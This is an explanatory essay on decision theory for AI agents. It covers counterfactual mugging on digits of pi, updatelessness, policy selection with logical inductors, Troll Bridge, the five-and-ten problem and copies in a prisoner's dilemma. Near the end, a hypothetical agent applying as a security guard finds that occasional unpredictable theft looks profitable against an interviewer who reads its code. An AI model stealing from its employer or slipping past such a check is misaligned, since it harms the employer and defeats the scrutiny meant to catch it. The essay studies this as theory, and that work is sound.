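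Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises a similar issue about agreements made before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in AI. It argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty, so the two sides have to make them early. This challenges the common view that lasting agreements should wait until people know more. In Wei Dai's problem, the agents made no such deal, but the staple maximiser wants the other agent to act as if they had.

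Nesov first argued in the discussion of Wei Dai's problem that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything. Both agents know the digit, so both can use it to work out a joint decision, and the staple maximiser has nothing left to offer. Wei Dai then considered a case where Omega explains the game before the agent can calculate the digit and lets it replace itself with a different agent. It would want a successor that hands over the universe, so an agent that would later refuse to do so has a reason to replace itself beforehand.

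This persuaded Nesov that he was confused. Before they know the digit, the two agents can cooperate for a large expected gain. Once they know it, the winner can only lose by cooperating, and the loser cannot persuade it to. Learning the digit makes their prospects worse whatever it is, which seemed wrong to him. He later suggested that there might be no paradox, because an agent that knows it has won is in a stronger bargaining position, but he soon withdrew that too.

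### Should an agent keep a fixed prior over mathematics?

Cousin_it thought that Wei Dai's problem was equivalent to counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, and in his 2012 post he turned the point about successors into an argument for paying. An AI has to write a program, P, that will face Omega. The AI can't work out the millionth digit of pi, but P will be able to. The AI keeps whatever P wins and only has to decide whether P should pay if Omega asks. Deciding that P should pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent that can bet on digits of pi at roughly even odds would accept.

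If agents should always do what they would have committed themselves to, then an agent that already knows the digit should also pay. It would need a fixed "logical prior" and would have to keep using it to choose its policy, however many mathematical facts it learned. Cousin_it found this startling because it seems to require the agent to accept bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after it has calculated that 2 + 2 = 4. Researchers have since tried to design agents that are updateless about their own calculations.

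Nesov objected that the AI could also tell P to calculate the digit and act on the result, just as one can tell somebody to look at a coin before choosing. Another participant answered that this makes no difference, because Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so P already knows everything the calculation could reveal when Omega asks.

The answer is correct about what P does in reality, but it doesn't cover Omega's prediction. If the digit is odd and Omega runs P unaltered, P will compute an odd digit even in the simulation, and it can safely follow Wei Dai's rule of paying only when the digit is odd. So for writing P to be equivalent to accepting the bet, Omega must somehow be able to determine what P would do with an even digit.

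Nesov's later objection concerns what an agent learns. Updateless decision theory works with a fixed collection of possible worlds. In some of them a box is empty and in others it is full, and the agent learns which kind of world it is in by looking inside. Looking doesn't change the collection, so it doesn't change the value of each policy over the whole collection.

Learning a logical fact changes which worlds the agent considers possible. If the digit is even, every working calculator in every possible world will show that it is even. Before the agent knows this, the policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950. Afterwards, it is worth −$100, because no possible world contains the $10,000. The agent therefore has two evaluations of the same policy, and updateless decision theory was not designed to choose between them. Nesov didn't know how to balance them, but he thought the agent should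 probably refuse to pay in this puzzle, although he had leaned towards paying in 2009.

A digit and a coin do differ in this way, but it doesn't follow that the agent should refuse. The earlier self who is writing P has to choose without knowing which worlds are possible. Even if the later evaluation is the correct one, it can't guide her choice because she can't make it yet.

Another argument for paying doesn't need impossible worlds. Suppose a thousand Omegas each make the offer about a different remote digit. About half the digits will be odd, so an agent that always pays spends around $50,000 and receives around $5 million. Cousin_it gave an argument of this kind, though he admitted that adding other Omegas was cheating. Nesov agreed, because the agent would then be coordinating with agents in other games, and the puzzle concerns only one game. I think most of the intuitive appeal of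 paying probably comes from imagining the repeated version, where the agent actually receives the rewards.

### Ranking impossible suppositions by the length of their proofs

If the digit is odd, then in ordinary logic the false supposition that it is even implies every statement. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are then both provable. One participant in the discussion of cousin_it's post objected that the puzzle therefore isn't well defined. An agent that checks the digit would find it odd, so there is no fact about what it would do after confirming that it was even. Supposing that its check had malfunctioned would change the puzzle into one about whether an agent can trust its own mind.

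The discussion proposed that Omega choose between the two statements by going with the one that has the shorter proof. Suppose the agent's program says to pay whenever Omega asks. Reading a few lines of code is enough to prove that it pays if the digit is even. To prove that it refuses if the digit is even, one would have to calculate a million digits of pi and derive a contradiction. Omega should therefore conclude that the agent would pay.

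The rule also gives the result Nesov wanted for an agent that pays only if it finds the digit odd. One can see from the code, without calculating anything, that such an agent refuses if the digit is even. Omega gets the same answer as it would by altering the program, but doesn't have to find the right part of the code to replace.

But the rule makes the agent's reward depend on how hard the digit is to calculate. If somebody finds a very short proof that the digit is odd, it might be quicker to prove by contradiction that the agent refuses than to prove from its code that it pays. An agent with a long program may be unable to prevent this, and a question raised in the reply to the proposal was why it should lose $10,000 as a result.

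One answer was that a logical coin has to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. If the question were as easy as whether 1 equals 1, the agent would have known the answer from the start and would never have committed itself to paying. This fits cousin_it's argument about successors, which applies only while the AI is unsure of the digit. It also means that no sharp line separates digits that work as coins from those that don't. Nesov added that proof lengths depend on which theorems one may use without proving them. If Omega treats the digit as an established theorem, it has a very short proof by contradiction for either statement.

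### A version in which paying always wins

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging loses $100 in the actual world. Chris Leong and cousin_it independently proposed a symmetrical version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays therefore gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while an agent that never pays gets nothing.

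The name comes from the choice the agent faces if it treats its behaviour after the other result as fixed. If the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and doesn't change the prize, whatever the agent would have done after tails. An agent that reasons this way after either result refuses whichever way the coin lands, and misses out on $9,900 that it could have had for certain.

Leong argued that people who consider only the branch they are in do worse in that very branch, so they must be wrong to ignore the others. If so, their reason for refusing in the original puzzle also fails.

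A critic answered that an agent can pay in the symmetrical version for purely selfish reasons. In the original puzzle, by contrast, the only beneficiary is somebody who doesn't exist. In the symmetrical version, an agent that pays after heads would almost certainly have paid after tails too, since the side of the coin is irrelevant, so it can expect to receive $10,000 in the actual world if it pays. Demski likewise noted that an evidential agent gets the $9,900 if it thinks its two choices are sufficiently correlated.

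Leong accepted the criticism and suggested asking for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that paying in one case wouldn't automatically mean paying in the other. This weakens the correlation between the two choices, but an agent that expects to treat the two sums alike still has a selfish reason to pay. The critic seems right that someone can consistently pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in the original one.

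Leong at first assumed that the symmetrical game could have no logical version, since an even digit could never have been odd. But a deterministic coin couldn't have landed differently either, and he concluded that one solution works for both games.

His solution is close to Wei Dai's distinction between a digit being different and an agent being told that it is different. Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a message saying that the digit is odd, whether or not that message describes a possible situation. A program has some output for every input, so the prediction is well defined. An agent that pays regardless of the message receives $9,900, as it did with the coin.

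This works for an agent that can't calculate the digit before it answers. An agent that can calculate it does better by refusing to pay when Omega's message matches its own result and paying when it doesn't. In reality, Omega tells the truth, so the agent refuses and keeps its $100. In Omega's prediction, the message is false, so the predicted agent pays, and the real agent collects the $10,000. An agent can't do this with a coin toss, because it can't calculate how the coin landed.

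## Can an agent choose well while ignoring some of its own calculations?

To pay Omega on a logical coin, an agent has to choose its policy using the credences it had before it calculated the digit. But it also has to understand the offer and judge how well Omega predicts, and it learns some of this by thinking too. Credences from too early in its reasoning are too crude to make sense of the bet, but if the agent uses credences from after it calculated the digit, it refuses to pay.

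Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) illustrates the problem with a bet on whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega asks the agent for $100 because the number is composite, but would have paid the agent $10,000 if it were prime. Paying is the better policy if the number has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being prime. An agent that knows only the number's size puts the chance at about 1 in 230 and refuses. If the agent notices that the number is odd, the chance rises to 1 in 115, which is still too low. If it also checks that 3 doesn't divide the number, the chance rises to 1 in 77, so the agent pays. A full test then shows that the number is composite, and the agent refuses again. The terms of the bet don't determine at which of these stages the agent should have chosen.

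Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles.

### The wrong kind of ignorance

One early design was meant to produce the required ignorance with a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that is never given any theorems. One part of the agent proves logical facts. Another part, without access to those facts, picks a policy that specifies what to do for every list of facts the first part might produce. The agent then applies this policy to the facts it has actually proved. Since the part that picks the policy is never given a theorem, it seems to have no way of getting information about the digit.

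But a powerful universal inductor can predict a distant digit of pi without a proof. A short program generates all the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for many digits and then departs from it needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where the change happens. If this takes 40 more bits, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the altered sequence gets about a trillionth of pi's prior probability. Given enough early digits, the inductor therefore assigns the correct distant digits probabilities close to 1, even without assuming the axioms of arithmetic.

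The design failed because it made the agent uncertain about which theory or sequence it was dealing with, rather than about what a given computation outputs. Someone who bets on the 10,000th decimal of pi knows the number is pi but not what the digit is. The priors over complete theories also represented uncertainty about theories. Some researchers had hoped this would be a useful analogy for uncertainty about long calculations, but an agent that already knows the digit has no reason to pay Omega when the digit is unfavorable.

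*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) works out what such an agent would do. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0, and gives it $2 if the digit is 1 and it would have paid on a 0. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts a policy of paying, because it knows it will never have to. If the digit is 0, it adopts a policy of refusing. The agent collects every reward and pays nothing, provided that Omega bases its decision on the policy the agent actually adopts.

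Omega might instead test the agent by altering its calculation of the digit. But the traders in an inductor compute pi in many ways, some of them hard to find. Suppose the digit is 1 and Omega tries to change it to 0 in the calculations of two inductors. In the first, Omega misses the traders that determine the result, so the inductor still concludes that the digit is 1 and would pay. In the second, Omega finds them, so the inductor concludes that the digit is 0 and would refuse. Only the first gets the reward, although both had the same beliefs about pi before Omega interfered. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that such a test is unfair because it rewards details of how an agent thinks.

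### Letting an early self choose the policy

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski instead keeps the agent ignorant by giving it little time to calculate before it chooses a policy. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly, uses its prices to choose the policy, and then runs the inductor for much longer. The policy is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action. If the full run lasts n days, the early stage ends on day f(n), where f grows without limit but more slowly than n. For example, the agent might choose the policy on day 100 and apply it to the prices of day 1,000,000.

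Suppose Omega offers the usual bet on a digit that takes more than 100 days to compute. On day 100, the prices for even and odd are both about 50 cents. Always paying is worth $4,950, while doing whatever looks best on day 1,000,000 is worth nothing, because the agent would refuse to pay once it knew the digit was even. So the agent chooses to pay.

Suppose someone else offers an ordinary $100 bet at even odds on the same digit and lets the agent pick a side. The best policy on day 100 is to back whichever side the later prices favour, which wins $100 almost every time. The agent can therefore use the calculation for this bet and ignore it in its deal with Omega. Not computing the digit would also protect that deal, but the agent would lose the nearly certain $100.

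The agent also tries out policies at unpredictable moments. Without these experiments, it might believe that taking a $10 note would harm it, always take a $5 note instead, and never discover its mistake.

These experiments cause trouble in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gains by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Suppose S has a proof. After enough time the inductor's prices reflect the proof, and the agent no longer crosses by choice. If it crosses anyway, it must be experimenting, so the troll blows up the bridge. So S is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent can follow the whole argument, so it proves S and stays off the bridge. Its occasional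 experiments then seem to confirm that crossing is dangerous.

A slower f only postpones this, because the early stage eventually runs long enough to find the proof. Demski had not checked the proof in detail. One reader doubted it and suggested testing a case in which a trader with 90% of the money favors crossing. The reply was that this trader would probably lose its influence as soon as the theorem-prover reported that crossing was bad, but that somebody should check.

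The choice of f is a more general weakness. A slower f lets the agent pay on easier digits, but makes it take longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f. In another example of his, a creator builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is somewhat bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. The early stage favors planting flowers only if it hasn't yet worked out that the agent exists. If its axioms describe the agent, this may be settled from the start.

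One reader suggested adding more stages, so that an even earlier self decides how a slightly later self should choose the policy. Another replied that each added stage gives more protection against knowing too much, but leaves the first decision to a more ignorant self. He thought the problem had no general solution, because the agent would already have to know which information it wanted to use.

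### Gains in the actual world and gains elsewhere

Ignoring a calculation is much easier to defend in some cases than in others. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. It can work out whether the predictor filled the opaque box, and it sees that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the box empty. An agent that chose its policy at an earlier stage that the predictor can simulate takes one box and gets the $1 million. If the predictor needs to be only 95% sure that the agent will take one box before filling it, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which occasionally earns the extra $1,000.

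*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls this "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent that ignores its calculation is better off in its actual situation. Paying in counterfactual mugging requires "mixed-upside" updatelessness, because the agent loses $100 and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes exists.

The mixed kind depends more on exact probabilities than the all-upside kind does. Taking one box is better than taking two at almost any credence about the predictor's calculation, but in the bet on the 100-digit number, paying was right at 1 in 77 and wrong at 1 in 115. It is also unclear which credence the agent should use for the number, because its credence changes after every few steps of thinking, whereas with a physical coin it can at least use the credence it had before the toss.

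A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to make this precise with an agent that relies on short proofs, a predictor that uses medium-length ones, and a digit that takes a long proof to settle. The agent can prove that a policy of paying gives either −$100 or $10,000, depending on whether the digit is odd or even. It can't prove that refusing gives nothing, because an agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute. For all the agent knows, the predictor could find a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. That alone would establish "if the digit is even, the agent pays", and the predictor would then reward an agent that refuses. So the agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

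Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need such a proof, since it can learn from experience which kinds of digits take a long time to compute. This seems to answer the objection, and the reader largely accepted it. But an inductor needs time to gain that experience, so the choice of f still matters.

Another reader proposed using the uncertainty Omega had when it chose the question, instead of the agent's own lost credences. Demski objected that the agent would then have to give up $10 for the sake of a million in a world it had always thought absurdly unlikely, just because Omega thought otherwise. The reader dropped the proposal for cases such as "the second prime number is 4", but pointed out that Omega's methods still matter, because nobody should pay an Omega that searches for complicated false statements to bet on.

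### Does every agent have to choose between learning and bargaining power?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, thinks that no method can avoid this conflict. In his comments on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024; UDT is updateless decision theory), he argues that an agent that updates can always learn something it would have been better off not knowing, while an agent that doesn't update is stuck with its early beliefs. Nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe in every possible environment.

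Knowing a digit of pi can help with mathematics, engineering or a quiz show. But if an agent lets the digit affect all its decisions, it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. If the agent knew that the digit would be useful only on a quiz show, it could compute it during the show and forget it afterwards, but it usually doesn't know in advance where a fact will help or hurt.

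The conflict is more serious between agents that try to predict each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits, and swerves if her opponent keeps going, avoids a crash. But if he knows she will do this, he will keep going. She might do better by committing to drive straight before finding out anything about him. Even thinking about what he is likely to do could weaken her position, so she has a reason to commit before thinking much at all. But if he reasons in the same way, both will commit to driving straight and they will crash.

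An agent can't learn everything and then use what it learned to decide which facts should influence it, because the facts would already be influencing that decision. An opponent can exploit this. If the decision doesn't depend on the facts, the agent has ignored them.

A defender of updateless decision theory can reply that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because after learning the digit it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. The example with the two bets on a digit shows that this is right for an agent that already has a good policy. But the earlier self has to decide how much to think before choosing that policy, which raises Soto's problem again. The conflict also may not matter often. Ignoring information helps only if others can predict the agent, and an agent can make itself hard to predict by using random numbers or complicated reasoning.

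A simpler proposal is for the agent to be updateless about observations but update on every calculation. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still cooperate in many situations like Newcomb's problem. It would lose money when Omega bets on digits the agent has already computed, but perhaps such bets are rare. If it expected one, it could commit in advance to paying or build another agent that would pay.

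Critics reply that bargaining often resembles such a bet, and that an agent may have to commit before it has thought enough to do so wisely. They also doubt that observations and calculations are clearly separate, citing W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp line divides truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. One can draw a line between any particular program's inputs and its internal steps, but it may fall in an odd place. An agent that calculates that a digit is even would refuse to pay Omega, while one that can't do the calculation and reads the same digit off a screen would pay, although both have learned the same fact. Still, the rule is clear and, unlike any version of full updatelessness, prevents an agent from being bound by its early mistakes in arithmetic.

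*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a different approach. Suppose the agent can look at an auxiliary bit before a counterfactual mugging on a second bit, and the two bits match 75% of the time. Omega asks for $1 on a 0 and pays $2 on a 1. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Paying only when the auxiliary bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1), or about $0.63. So the agent should look, provided the auxiliary bit stays the same when Omega considers the other outcome of the second bit.

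On this view, an agent should update on everything that Omega holds fixed, and be updateless only about what Omega varies. This is a good rule when the predictor's method is known, but it is much harder to apply to mathematics, because it is unclear which other facts would stay the same if a digit of pi were different.

### Revising the prior without conditioning

Several researchers have looked for a position between updating on everything and updating on nothing. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski revised in May 2026, describes the aim as letting an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence. The proposals differ in which changes they allow.

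The term "open-minded updatelessness" comes from a 2023 paper of that name by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. The paper considers agents that have never thought of some possibilities, as opposed to being unsure about them. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of that possibility from the start. It then follows the policy that looks best from this revised prior, still without conditioning on what it has observed.

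The main example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice's policy. Alice loses 10 points if she crashes, 1 if she swerves, and none if she drives on and the other driver swerves. She plans always to drive on, because a driver who predicts this will swerve. Then she sees him drive on, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy and would drive on whatever she did. If she decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 1/2, driving on has an expected loss of 5 points, so she swerves. If she decides on 5%, the expected loss is only 0.5 points, so she drives on. An agent that conditioned on what it saw would swerve in both cases, because driving on would cause a crash.

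A normal driver can exploit this. If he foresees that driving on will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, he drives on, and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Alice could protect herself by refusing to reconsider in such cases, but she would crash into drivers who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because it is the best policy under the prior Alice now thinks she should have had.

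The proposal leaves open how to set the revised prior and whether to update on logical evidence. It would presumably let an agent reconsider if it realised that Omega might bet only on even digits, a possibility it hadn't thought of before. But the agent had already considered that the digit might be 8, so it would still pay after learning that it is. The proposal deals with gaps in an agent's first prior rather than with ordinary mistakes that the agent is confident in.

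### Betting on the same digit forever

Demski's defence of open-mindedness concerns those mistakes. Suppose a coin has landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and the agent pays. Omega then makes the same offer about the same toss every week, forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid $100 after tails. If money is worth the same each week, an updateless agent that pays once will pay forever, because the calculation never changes. Demski expects that many people who would pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

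One reader replied that the repeated offer is no different from a single offer with a recurring payment, and Demski agreed that the example persuades mainly people who already share his intuition. He thinks a second example is better. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will live in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the normal way, but it finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent will refuse Omega's offers on Earth, even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World.

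To learn about many kinds of world, an agent needs a broad prior, which will include some worlds like Lizard World. An ordinary Bayesian can also have strange beliefs, such as that God will reward people after death for not eating apples. But evidence can lower the Bayesian's credence in this, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving Lizard World its original weight. Another reader suggested that worlds with opposite rewards would cancel out. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

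His proposed condition, "Eventual Learning", requires an agent always to use the credences it had after updating on everything up to some earlier time. That earlier time must keep moving forward without limit, so the agent can be updateless about any fact only temporarily. Suppose the agent always uses its credences from half its present age. If it computes the digit in week 10, it keeps paying until week 20, when its credences from week 10 take effect, and then stops.

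The delay lets the agent accept some of Omega's offers without funding an impossible world indefinitely. However, the agent at the start would not have chosen to stop in week 20 and, if it could, would replace itself with one that kept paying. A critic raises this objection in Demski's imagined dialogue. Demski answers that nobody had proved at the time that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that an agent with a very broad prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results showing that, under certain assumptions, agents using several versions of updateless decision theory would leave themselves unchanged. One commenter had argued that an early decision to bind oneself may be correlated with different facts from the later decision it replaces, so the early self would want to change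 even an updateless successor.

Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that standard updateless theory assumes a prior that already fits the problem, though he doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality. His deeper reason for open-mindedness is that people don't know exactly what their prior is, or ought to be. If we were designing an AI and had narrowed the right human prior down to two candidates, we would want the AI to find out which was correct rather than always give each half the weight.

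### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also considers how often to pay if the agent treats the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega makes the $100 offer five times on the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. Nash bargaining, a standard method from game theory, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If both would get nothing without one, the agent should pay twice:

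| Times the agent pays | Wealth if Omega rewards it | Wealth if Omega charges it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected wealth would pay all five times. But the result in the table depends on both sides getting nothing if they don't agree. If failing to agree instead means refusing Omega and keeping the $500, the side that has to pay can only lose, so it has no reason to bargain. Demski recognises this and supposes that the payments are part of a larger agreement.

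*Geometric UDT* (2025) makes this idea a specific proposal. Demski divides the prior into hypotheses and uses the behaviour of an agent that updates normally as the fallback. The agent then picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over this fallback under each hypothesis, so the policy should do no worse than the fallback under any of them.

His example is an AI that has to find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, which are equally likely. It can produce puppies worth 90 if people value puppies, or rainbows worth 100 if they value rainbows. Even an updateless AI will look at the evidence and produce whichever one people value, since this is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

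This changes if the hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors". If people value puppies, they also value the puppies that the AI would have made if people had valued rainbows, and the same goes for rainbows. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100 on average, while following the evidence is still worth 95. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Geometric UDT rules out this policy because it is worth less under the puppy hypothesis than the 90 that an AI that updates would achieve. No policy improves on following the evidence under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the AI follows the evidence.

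The AI acts as if it had given puphies a probability of 10/19, the value at which the two hypotheses balance, rather than its actual 1/2. Demski calls this a "fair" prior. One reader objected that always making rainbows is right, because people with such values don't care which world they are in and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the 50-50 split described people's actual preferences. He thinks it is wrong if people have definite values and the split only describes their uncertainty about what those values are.

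Geometric UDT gives a less welcome answer for a single bet with Omega on a digit of pi, because the agent refuses to pay. Refusing is the default, and if the two hypotheses are "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd", paying would leave the first one $100 worse off than refusing. The agent would pay if Omega made a second offer with the roles reversed, because each hypothesis would then gain $9,900. So the agent makes exchanges that benefit both hypotheses, but refuses the one-sided gamble that led people to propose updateless decision theory for logical coins.

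The method also fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero, even when all the other hypotheses could benefit. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but he doesn't say how to choose it.

### Committing oneself with present knowledge

All these proposals have the agent defer somewhat to a prior it no longer holds. A more sceptical view is that consistency with one's earlier self is a poor reason to do so. Bayesians value consistency because inconsistent bets can guarantee a loss, and they can tolerate a poor prior because evidence usually corrects it. An updateless agent lacks this correction, so if its prior includes credences about mathematics, a single early error could determine its policy forever.

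The alternative is to apply evidential decision theory to policies instead of single actions. The agent updates on everything it has learned, including its own calculations, and then commits to the policy that looks best for the situations it expects to face. It would agree in advance to pay Omega on digits it hasn't computed, but would refuse if Omega first appeared after it had computed the digit.

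This agent loses only in problems it doesn't foresee, which seems acceptable. But if it can rewrite itself from the moment it starts running, it may make commitments while it knows almost nothing, and the earlier problem returns. A prior that made nearly every commitment look unattractive until the agent had learned more would help, though it is unclear whether one can be constructed. The agent may also need to do a good deal of mathematics before it sees any reason to commit, so it would at least know that mathematics by then.

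## Is an agent's own choice evidence about mathematics?

In the puzzles so far, Omega bet on digits and primes, which have nothing to do with the agent. But if the agent is a program, its choice is a logical fact too, because its code and input fix its output just as the definition of pi fixes the 10,000th decimal. The agent doesn't know its output while deliberating and learns it by choosing. It then also knows something about every computation that depends on that output, such as a copy of the program running elsewhere or a predictor's simulation of it.

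### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the agent's own payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
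| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A causal agent assigns a fixed probability p to its copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

But the two copies compute the same function on the same input, so it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the function's output expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Cooperating is still better with imperfect copies, as long as the probability that they make the same choice is above 75%. If that probability is 90%, for example, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

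Many decision theorists still think defection is rational, because nothing the agent does affects its copy. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could rewrite one of the agents after the copying should make it defect. But someone writing a program that will play against a copy of itself should make it cooperate.

*Operationalizing FDT* has a more extreme example. Somebody simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press a green button, and loses $1 for each copy that presses it. A causal agent that expects the other two copies to act alike sees no reason to press, because if both press it wins the prize anyway, and if neither does it can't win. So no copy presses, and the agent gets nothing instead of the $997 it would get if all three pressed.

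### Why conditioning on an action goes wrong

The obvious way to use this evidence is to condition on "the program outputs a" for each action a, and choose the action with the best expected result. But only one of these statements is true. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code gives the false ones a probability of 0, so conditioning on them means dividing 0 by 0. An agent with limited computing power can put this off, but the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to false statements also approach 0 as it keeps thinking. As the agent gets better at predicting itself, its credences become less informative about the options it rejects.

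The agent could ignore any action to which it assigns probability 0, but then its prior can determine its choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an evidential agent, Eve, who faces Newcomb's problem. If Eve is certain that she will take both boxes, she can't evaluate taking only one, so she takes both. Likewise, if she is certain that she will take one, she does so whatever the boxes contain.

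Conditioning on an action can also mislead an agent when the action is very unlikely. Suppose an agent at a fork almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The right-hand road is worth 10 and the left-hand road 5, but a damaged agent would go on to lose 100 through other mistakes. Conditional on turning right, the agent expects −90, so it turns left. This prediction is accurate for the rare cases where it turns right, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that if this reasoning is why the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong.

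Conditioning on a choice can also make a bad option look good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If the agent learned that it had taken the $1, it might conclude that it had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if no such man exists, taking the $1 would leave the agent $99 poorer than taking the $100.

### The five-and-ten problem

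An agent that relies on proofs can make a similar mistake even when no uncertainty is involved. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. A short program, U, represents the universe and returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent's program, A, spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, U outputs y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

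Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, U outputs 0". If A searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no proof of P.

1. Suppose P has a proof. A will find it and output 5.
2. U will then output 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A will not output 10, so the second half is true as well, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true in ordinary logic.
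4. So P is true if it is provable.

The axioms A uses can prove all of this from the two programs' code. Löb's theorem then implies that P itself is provable. A finds the proof and takes the $5. The same theorem explains why the agent doesn't cross the bridge in Demski's policy-selection example.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but everything in it is correct. Since A doesn't output 10, "if A outputs 10, U outputs 0" is true, and so is "if A outputs 10, U outputs a million". A mistakes a true fact about its own program for a fact about what the $10 is worth. More thinking doesn't help, and experience can't correct the mistake because A never takes the $10.

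The result depends partly on details of the code. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof that gives a payoff for each action, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever action pays more. It takes the $10, because a few lines of U's code are enough to show what each action pays. But if we replace U with an equivalent program that is hard to analyse, the proof of the actual payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof hardly changes. Being only 95% sure that it faces this problem doesn't protect the agent either, because the same argument applies to the case where it does face it.

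Löb's original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited resources. A real program with little time is therefore not necessarily safe. Critch's version also has a benefit, because programs that can prove things about each other can use it to reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

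### Troll Bridge

A common defence against spurious proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action takes that action at once. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of P would let A prove that it won't take the $10, and A would then take it, so the first step of the argument fails. An agent with this rule and consistent axioms can never prove which action it will take.

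Agents that learn from experience can achieve something similar by occasionally trying each action at unpredictable moments. But an action taken unpredictably may have a different result from the same action chosen deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who would never steal. He might not foresee a single random theft, or might not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent tries it. But if the agent concluded that it should steal deliberately, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

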